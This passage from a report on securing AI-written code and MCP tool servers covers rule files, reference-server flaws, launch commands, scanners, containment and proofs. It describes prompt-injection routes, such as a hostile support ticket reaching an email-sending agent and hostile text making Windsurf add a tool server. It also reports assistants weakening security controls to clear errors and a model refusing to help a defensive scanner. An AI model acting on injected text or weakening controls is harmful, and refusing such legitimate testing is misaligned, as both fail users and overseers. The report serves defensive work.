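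Many teams reasonably want an assistant to "follow the existing style", but in a project with insecure code, following that instruction also means writing more insecure code.

### Security prompts and rule files

Developers can put standing instructions in a rule file, which the assistant reads at the start of every task. OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source software security, publishes a guide to writing these files and recommends keeping them concise, specific and actionable. Several experiments have tested whether such instructions work, either in a prompt or in a file.

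*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) is the largest test on complete applications. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as parameterised queries, hashed passwords and access control. Scanners checked all 400 applications.

| | Plain prompt | With security paragraph |
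|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Severe findings in the applications' own code (total) | 103 | 54 |
| Severe known flaws in outside packages (total) | 198 | 344 |
| Outside packages listed per application | 3.1 | 6.4 |

The paragraph of security requirements cut the findings by about a third with both assistants, and halved the severe ones in the code they wrote. It also doubled the number of outside packages, which brought more known flaws, partly because the assistants treated the requirements as features to build. Among applications with no user accounts, 95% of those built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% of those built without it.

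All the severe package flaws that the paragraph added came from three packages and their dependencies. The 12 applications that used only alternatives to such packages had none. Andročec therefore suggests naming the libraries to use as well as the protections. The idea is plausible, but it rests on a small group of applications, and the experiment didn't test it.

Most of the improvement came from fixing problems that scanners detect easily, such as missing security headers and cookie settings. The paragraph also included an instruction to add permission checks, but scanners often don't detect when these are missing. The reduction of a third is therefore weak evidence about missing permission checks, the most common flaw in the audit of live applications.

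Bartlett's *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?* reports Cisco's test of its own 22 security rules, which GPT-5 could consult through a tool server while writing code. Over 2,717 short tasks, the rules reduced scanner findings by 36%, from 415 to 264. In the largest of the three sets of tasks, however, the share of answers with no findings rose only from 91.2% to 93.1%, because most answers were already clean without the rules. Cisco has an interest in the result, but Bartlett acknowledges that nobody checked the findings by hand and that the tasks were snippets, not whole services.

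Specific rules look even better in an experiment in *Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026). Five models each did 50 tasks from areas such as payments and logins, with and without a 267-word list of rules the code had to satisfy, including the usual fix for path traversal. Where the two versions differed in the number of defects, the one written with the rules had fewer in 95 of 100 cases. Bandit, a standard scanner, found 53 issues of medium or high severity in the code written without the rules and 11 in the code written with them.

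Dhuri wrote the rules, the tasks and nine of the automated checks, and designed the tasks to invite the mistakes that the rules forbid. Fixing the analysis in advance prevented Dhuri from picking a favourable one later, but the experiment mainly shows that models follow a clear rule when it applies. It can't show whether 267 words of rules cover what goes wrong in a real project. Bandit's result is more convincing because that scanner wasn't built around the rules.

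Other tests found little or no benefit:

- Kharma and colleagues (2026), whom Andročec cites, compared prompting methods across five models and four languages. The methods changed which kinds of flaw appeared, but didn't significantly reduce the total.
- In an experiment by Blain and Noiseux that Dhuri cites, a general instruction to write secure code lowered the share of vulnerable code by only four percentage points.
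- *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which weakness to avoid in each task. The share of solutions that worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks out of 186. When the model had to predict the likely weaknesses itself, the share was 14.5%, but the share of solutions that worked at all fell from 57% to 50%.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between models. *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports a test of early-2025 models by the company Backslash Security. Adding "make sure you are writing secure code" to the prompt raised the share of secure answers from 10% to 20% for GPT-4o and from 60% to 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reminder can only help a model use what it has already learned. GPT-4o's share reached 65% when the prompt named a published set of secure coding practices.

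How much instructions help also depends on the kind of flaw. Hashing passwords is a standard rule that a model can apply almost anywhere. But in one task from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, a login check answered slightly faster in some cases, which let an outsider work out which usernames existed. The name of that weakness doesn't indicate where it will arise in a project of 200,000 lines. Relatedly, Andročec suggests that instructions help most when an assistant is building something new and still choosing the defaults.

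A new agent integration is on the favourable side of that line, at least at first. The shop's owner would probably benefit from asking for production-ready code and installing a security skill, and both take little effort. But neither contains the rule that matters most to the shop. The owner could add it to the request by writing, "A customer may see and change only their own orders, and every tool must enforce this." That states a goal and leaves the method to the assistant, and the words "every tool" cover the eleven old ones. How much it would help is a guess, since none of these experiments had an assistant build an agent. The owner would also have to think of the rule, and the audit suggests that most people who build applications this way don't.

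## Secure templates and automated checks

A rule in a prompt helps only if somebody thinks to include it and the assistant follows it. Safe starting code doesn't require either. Automated checks on the finished program and limits on what the program can access also still work when the assistant omits something.

### How one example spreads a flaw

A reference server is a published example of how to build a tool server. Developers copy it, install it as a package or show it to an assistant, and they get its mistakes along with its features.

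Anthropic published an MCP server for SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a single file. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an ordinary SQL injection flaw in that server. In its example, a customer's message to a support desk could use the flaw to create a second ticket, already marked as ready for an agent to handle. Any hostile instructions in that ticket would skip the screening for new tickets and reach an agent that can send email, which would make a prompt injection more likely to succeed.

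Trend Micro reported the flaw in June 2025. Anthropic had archived the code on 29 May and had always described it as a demonstration, not for production use. Anthropic replied that the report was out of scope, and it does not plan a patch. That is a defensible rule for deciding which reports to act on, but archiving a project does not fix its copies, and people had forked the repository more than 5,000 times. The repository probably held other reference servers too, so nobody knows how many of those forks run the SQLite code, and Trend Micro's estimate of thousands of affected agents is a guess.

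Download figures for a similar server are better evidence that people keep using abandoned code. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a SQL injection flaw that let callers bypass the read-only restriction in Anthropic's reference server for the Postgres database. Anthropic deprecated the server in July 2025, but its package still had 21,000 downloads a week in August, many of them probably by automated systems. A fork fixes the flaw, but only for those who switch to it.

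Copying a fix without understanding it can also leave a problem in place. Trend Micro's sample patch for the SQLite server lets a caller send values separately from the query, and rejects any query that contains a semicolon to prevent a second command from following the first. But the caller still writes the query, and a single command can delete a table or read every record. Opening the database in read-only mode would prevent the deletion, but a developer would have to replace the general query tool with narrower ones, such as the shop's order lookup, to stop a caller from reading every record.

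### The dispute over launch commands

Software kits pass on their defaults even more directly than examples do, because developers call a kit's code without seeing it. MCP's official kits include a function that starts a tool server on the same machine. The developer supplies a command, such as "python", and its arguments, such as the server's filename. The kit runs the command and exchanges messages with the new program over stdio, the program's standard input and output channels.

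OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in 2026, treats this function as a critical vulnerability. The function runs any command it receives. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run. This is dangerous when an application accepts the command from an outsider, for example through a settings page where users can add tool servers. OX ran commands on six companies' live platforms this way, and its research led to more than 30 disclosures and at least ten CVEs. OX blames a design decision by Anthropic that other kits, such as LangChain's, have inherited.

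According to Model Context Protocol's published security policy, the SDK doesn't try to protect a tool server and the program that starts it from each other, because the program already controls the server and the server can already run any code. The policy states that the SDK's stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that developers who want isolation have to provide it. This is a general policy of the project, which Anthropic created and the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts, not a reply to OX. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable", but acknowledges that a service which starts tool servers on request can turn a flaw in a web page into control of the whole machine.

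The two sides largely agree about what the function does but disagree about who should prevent its misuse. The usual remedy for command injection, passing arguments separately and without a shell, doesn't help if an outsider chose the command itself. The launch code that the security firm Cantina quotes from the TypeScript kit already does this.

OX's tests on live platforms show that professional developers make this mistake. Its headline estimate, that the design exposes more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers, is much weaker evidence because the download count includes applications that run only commands their own developers wrote, which don't have this problem.

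OX suggested that developers list the permitted commands in advance, or that the kit refuse arbitrary commands unless the developer sets an option with a name like `allow_unsafe_command_execution`. The option would be useful with coding assistants because a reviewer or scanner could search for it. But an assistant whose code fails without the option may add it, much as assistants weaken other security controls to clear an error.

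A list of permitted commands has limits too. llmist, a little-known kit for building agents, blocks commands that aren't on its list unless the developer marks a server as trusted, but its *MCP Security* warns that a permitted command such as npx can still download and run a malicious package. Flowise, a platform for building agents, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX found that one of the permitted commands had an option for running other commands.

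The safer design fixes the arguments as well as the command. If the shop's owner wanted a page for choosing tool servers, the code could look like this:

```python
SERVERS = {
    "orders": StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["orders.py"]),
    "returns": StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["returns.py"]),
}
server = SERVERS[choice]  # an unknown name causes an error
```

The user sends only a name, and nothing they type becomes part of a command. The program that launches the servers has to apply this rule itself. OX found that another platform, Letta, offered only remote connections on its web page, but the program behind the page also accepted launch commands.

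### The same prompts in two frameworks

A framework supplies the common parts of an application, which can include some of its security. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, a report from the research group Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested how much difference this makes. Claude Code and Codex each built the same web application three times in FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times in Next.js, a JavaScript one. The prompts described features such as logins, file uploads and an administrator's page, but left most security choices open. Ong and Vikati then ran 25 tests of requirements in the prompts, such as letting users see only their own records.

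| | FastAPI | Next.js, average | Next.js, range | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 96% | 73% | 60–92% | 23 points |
| Codex | 92% | 75% | 56–88% | 17 points |

The 23-point gap in the report is for Claude Code alone. Across both agents, the gap averages 20 points, or five of the 25 tests.

The agents received the same six prompts in the same order, so the task can't explain the gap. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of it to six tests that FastAPI and its standard components handle automatically. These components check the format of inputs, process uploaded files and control which other websites can call the application. In Next.js, the agents had to write this code themselves and often got it wrong. Two of Claude Code's three Next.js applications, for example, let users upload program files, although the prompt allowed only two kinds of data file.

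The other half of the gap comes from weaker code elsewhere in the Next.js applications. The cause could be an indirect effect of the framework, differences between the two starting projects, or how well the agents know each language. With one project per framework, the experiment can't separate these explanations. All six Next.js applications also failed a basic test of whether they worked, while all six FastAPI ones passed, so some of the lost points may reflect broken features rather than missing protection.

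Neither framework supplied protections that nobody had mentioned. None of the 12 applications limited repeated login attempts or sent the standard security headers, which make browsers block certain attacks. FastAPI also weakens security by publishing a description of every address in the application by default, and both agents left that description open to anyone in production.

### Requirements, recommendations and defaults

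Software is secure by default if it is safe as supplied and a developer must act to make it unsafe. Much of the official guidance for tool servers doesn't make them secure by default, because it relies on developers to follow it.

Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent's program that offers one-click installation of local tool servers must first show the user the exact command in full, warn that it is potentially dangerous, and get explicit approval. The code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor already show such a dialog, according to an earlier Model Context Protocol proposal. The protocol only recommends running the server in isolation, with little access to files and the network. A program that meets only the requirements therefore does not protect users who approve every dialog.

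The current guidance also covers a newer risk. MCP no longer keeps a session between calls, so a server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the agent a reference called a handle. The agent sends the handle back with each later call. The server should tie the handle to the verified user and reject it from anyone else. It must not accept the handle itself as proof of who is calling, since somebody else could guess or obtain it. An assistant could easily leave out the user check, because a server without it works correctly in any test with one user.

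Even a strict requirement has no effect if a program's author ignores it. Anthropic acknowledges that secure coding guidelines used to be difficult to enforce, and now puts its own in a file that Claude Code reads. This makes the assistant more likely to read the rules, but they are still instructions and have the same limits as security prompts and skills.

Defaults in code take effect even if nobody reads them. For example, *Security model for Vault MCP server* describes a tool server for Vault, HashiCorp's product for storing passwords and keys. The server communicates over stdio by default, so it isn't open to the network unless somebody changes the setting.

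| Software or guidance | What happens automatically | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript kit | It starts tool servers without a shell | Decide which programs may start |
| llmist | It refuses launch commands that aren't on its list | Confine the programs it does start |
| HashiCorp's server for Vault | It communicates only with a local program | Protect it before opening it to a network |
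| FastAPI | It checks the format of inputs | Check who may see each record |
| MCP's security guidance | Nothing, because it is a document | Everything it requires or recommends |

An assistant that starts from a template with the right defaults has fewer chances to make a mistake. The shop's template could include the order lookup with its ownership check, a database account that can read only the orders table, and a single place that all tool calls pass through. No published experiment has measured how much such a template would improve assistant-written agents.

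### Tracing input to dangerous operations

A template can't cover everything an assistant adds later, so the finished program also needs checks. The simplest checks are scanners that look for known bad patterns. Ong and Vikati ran five such tools on their 12 applications, including the ones that accepted program files, and the tools reported nothing.

Taint analysis goes further by following data through a program. It has four steps:

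1. The tool marks every place where an outsider's data can enter. In a tool server, that includes every argument the model supplies.
2. It marks dangerous operations, such as running a command or opening a file.
3. It follows each value through the program, including when one function passes it to another under a different name.
4. It raises an alert if a value reaches a dangerous operation without passing through a recognised safeguard.

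Suppose the shop's server opens product manuals. The filename comes from the model, so the tool marks it and follows it to the line that opens the file. If the code first checks that the file's final location is inside the manuals folder, the tool raises no alert.

The same analysis can't find the shop's most important flaw, which is that one customer can see another's order. An order number passed to the database through a parameterised query looks safe whether or not the order belongs to the person asking. Catching the flaw still requires automatically running the test in which one customer asks for another's order after every change.

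VIPER-MCP, which Sun and colleagues built for tool servers, adds a second stage to taint analysis. The first stage looks for command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, using a list of 367 dangerous functions in JavaScript and Python. In the second stage, VIPER-MCP starts the server, connects it to an agent and has language models write requests that try to trigger each suspected flaw. Monitoring code inside the server records whether data from these requests reaches the dangerous function. VIPER-MCP reports a flaw only if it observes a real effect.

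VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories, about one for every 376. This rate is far lower than in studies that count anything suspicious, partly because VIPER-MCP uses a strict standard of proof. It also can only check servers it is able to run, and it ignores SQL injection, logic errors and faulty logins.

In a separate test, VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 servers that experts considered sound, and missed ten of 130 vulnerable ones (7.7%). But 67 of the vulnerable servers were in the test because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. If it found all 67 again, it missed ten of the other 63 (16%). The misses involved kinds of flaw that it doesn't look for, such as SQL injection.

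The results also depended heavily on which models wrote and scored the test requests. With GPT-5.4 mini in that role, the system triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it triggered flaws in at most two, because the model refused to help write attacks. A company that switched models could therefore get clean reports because its check had stopped working. Including a few servers with known flaws in every run would reveal such a failure.

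Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPGuard*, cover a wider range of threats, but their paper is mainly a survey, although its title refers to automatic detection. They point out that a tool's plain-language description can also contain an attack, since the model reads it as guidance. Taint analysis of the server's code wouldn't detect such an attack. They also describe systems that monitor an agent's calls while it runs, which could catch some attacks that a scan misses.

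### Flaws that need two tools

Tools that look harmless individually can be dangerous together, as with the file-writing and command tools in *Agent Smith in Action*. Ordinary taint analysis misses these cases because neither tool calls the other. The model selects them one after the other at runtime.

Zha and colleagues use a language model to assess, for every pair of tools in a server, whether one could supply something that the other uses, such as a file. Ordinary code then keeps only the combinations that start with an outsider's input and end in a dangerous operation. Nearly a third of the system's 27,123 unconfirmed reports involve more than one tool.

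To check that the combinations mattered, the researchers tried to cause the same harm using only the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed combinations. They failed every time. A review of each tool separately could therefore have missed all of these combinations, although they came from only nine servers.

They also compared their system, SCAN-MCP, with other scanners on the same 100 servers:

| Scanner | Flaws reported | Confirmed by hand | Share confirmed |
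|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which matches known patterns | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| A language model without SCAN-MCP's other steps | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

SCAN-MCP was clearly the most accurate, but it missed many flaws. It found 105 of the confirmed flaws in single tools, while the language model alone found 44 others. The servers therefore had at least 149 such flaws, and SCAN-MCP caught at most 70% of them. The true share could be much lower, since nobody knows how many flaws went undetected by every scanner.

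SCAN-MCP missed some flaws because the filters that removed false reports also removed real ones. With the filters off, it produced 369 more reports, of which 44 were real, so somebody would have had to read about eight extra reports to find each extra flaw. That could be worthwhile for a bank, but the shop's owner couldn't judge any of the reports.

SCAN-MCP also examines one server at a time. If the shop's order tools and email tools are on separate servers, it won't check whether an agent could read a customer's address with one and send it to an outsider with the other.

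### Asking the model to review its own code

Scanners catch only the patterns their designers anticipated, so a language model that reviews code might catch other mistakes. The assistant could even review its own work. Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested this in *Broken by Default* on flaws they had found with formal verification, a mathematical analysis of what a program can do.

One study gave seven models 500 programming requests each and examined the 3,500 results with COBALT, a tool made by the researchers' company. COBALT first looks for suspicious code. For some patterns, it then expresses the danger as a formula and uses a program called a solver to check whether any input makes the formula true.

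One example is code that reserves memory for *n* numbers of four bytes each. If the computer stores the total in 32 bits, any total above 4,294,967,295 wraps round to zero and continues from there. For *n* = 1,073,741,825, the correct total is 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the stored result is 4. The program reserves four bytes and then tries to write more than a billion numbers. Checking the size of *n* before reserving the memory prevents this.

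COBALT flagged at least one flaw in 55.8% of the results. The solver confirmed only 1,055 individual flaws, so at most 30% of the results had a proved one, although people sometimes describe all the flagged results as proved. Even a proof depends on assumptions about the computer and the program's input. In the example, a 64-bit computer normally has room for the full total, and the program may never accept such a large *n*. Blain and Noiseux built working demonstrations for six of seven flaws they selected. In the seventh, the model's code was unsafe, but a recent version of Python blocked the path traversal by default.

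For the review experiment, they returned 89 programs with proved flaws to the models that had written them, and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. If models recognised the same share of everything COBALT had flagged, and every detection led to a correct fix, the share of results that were still flawed would be:

55.8% × (1 − 0.787) = 11.9%

A single review would therefore remove nearly four-fifths of the flawed results, a large improvement for little effort. But the figure of about 12% is a best case, for several reasons.

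The two percentages come from different experiments. The 78.7% comes from an earlier set of 50 requests to an older Claude model and covers only proven flaws. COBALT flagged 64.8% of the results in that set, and using that figure instead would leave 14% flawed. With only 89 programs, the detection rate could plausibly range from about 70% to 87%.

Fixes can also fail. If 80% of detections led to a correct fix, the share of programs still flawed would be 55.8% × (1 − 0.787 × 0.8), or 21%. A program may have several flaws, and fixing one can leave the others in place or add a new one.

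The reviewers saw only vulnerable programs, so the result doesn't measure false alarms, which would lead to unnecessary changes to sound code. False alarms could be common, since in Trend Micro's search people rejected nearly four in five of the suspected flaws that an AI reviewer had kept.

Most of these flaws are visible in a few lines of code, unlike a missing ownership check. The shop's owner would get more from a review by including the ownership rule in the request.

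### Limiting what a flawed server can do

Some flaws will get through any combination of templates and checks. Containment limits the damage by restricting which files, credentials and network connections a program can use, regardless of how its code is written.

For the shop, the order tools could run in a container with settings like these:

```yaml
services:
  order-tools:
    image: shop-order-tools
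    user: "1000"             # not an administrator
    read_only: true          # cannot change its own files
    cap_drop: [ALL]          # no special system privileges
    networks: [orders-only]
networks:
  orders-only:
    internal: true           # no direct route to the internet
```

The database and the agent's program would also join the `orders-only` network. If an outsider ran a command in this container, the command couldn't read the owner's documents or contact an outside address directly. It could still use the server's database password, so that password should belong to an account that can only read orders.

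A tool that needs internet access requires a different network limit. Model Context Protocol suggests sending the tool's requests through an egress proxy, a separate program that blocks connections to internal addresses. It also advises against writing custom address checks, which tend to miss some of the many ways to write the same address.

The file that lists an agent's tool servers should be stored where the agent can't write to it. OX found that Windsurf, another coding assistant, could edit this file. Hostile text could therefore get Windsurf to add an entry, and the program named in that entry would start without further approval.

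Assistants often write the containment settings too, and these are sometimes insecure. In IOActive's tests, 70% of the answers about containers were vulnerable. The AWS Security Blog warns that generated code can default to unrestricted permissions and open network access, because agents optimise for completing the task. It recommends separating the agent that reads untrusted content from the one that takes trusted actions, and giving the first read-only access. This separation resembles prompt injection defences that keep outside text away from powerful tools.

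Containment can't prevent misuse of access that the agent needs. The order tools have to read orders and the agent has to send email, so if an ownership check is missing, the agent would still email one customer another customer's address. The database can close this gap if someone writes a rule that it applies to each row.

### What a proof covers

A solver can also show that no harmful input exists. This is stronger evidence than a passing test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried. If the solver checks every step of the argument, nobody has to trust the assistant that wrote the code.

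The hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Different ways of checking can give opposite results for the same kind of code. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared C++ programs written by people with programs written by three open models. Sanitizers, which watch a running program for errors such as writing outside the reserved memory, detected errors in 8–10% of the models' programs and 2–3% of the human ones. The formal verifier ESBMC gave the opposite ranking, with somewhat lower odds of failure for the AI-written programs. Among the human programs on which it reached a verdict, about 60% failed.

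A verifier checks every input its assumptions allow, including some the program would never receive, which probably explains part of the much higher failure rate. A failed verification is therefore not always a practical vulnerability. ESBMC was also inconclusive on some programs, which need another kind of check.

A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. Proving that the shop's tool server never writes outside its memory would not establish who can see which order. That would require proving a property like "every order this function returns belongs to the customer in the session". If that proof succeeded, no email could make the function return another customer's order, even if the email completely fooled the model.

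The proof would still assume that the session identifies the right customer, which depends on the mail system, and that the database runs the query correctly. It would cover only that function, so the refund tool would need its own proof. If an assistant wrote both the code and the property being proved, it could leave the ownership rule out of both, and the proof would still succeed. The owner should therefore read the property, which may be a single sentence, even if nobody reads the code.
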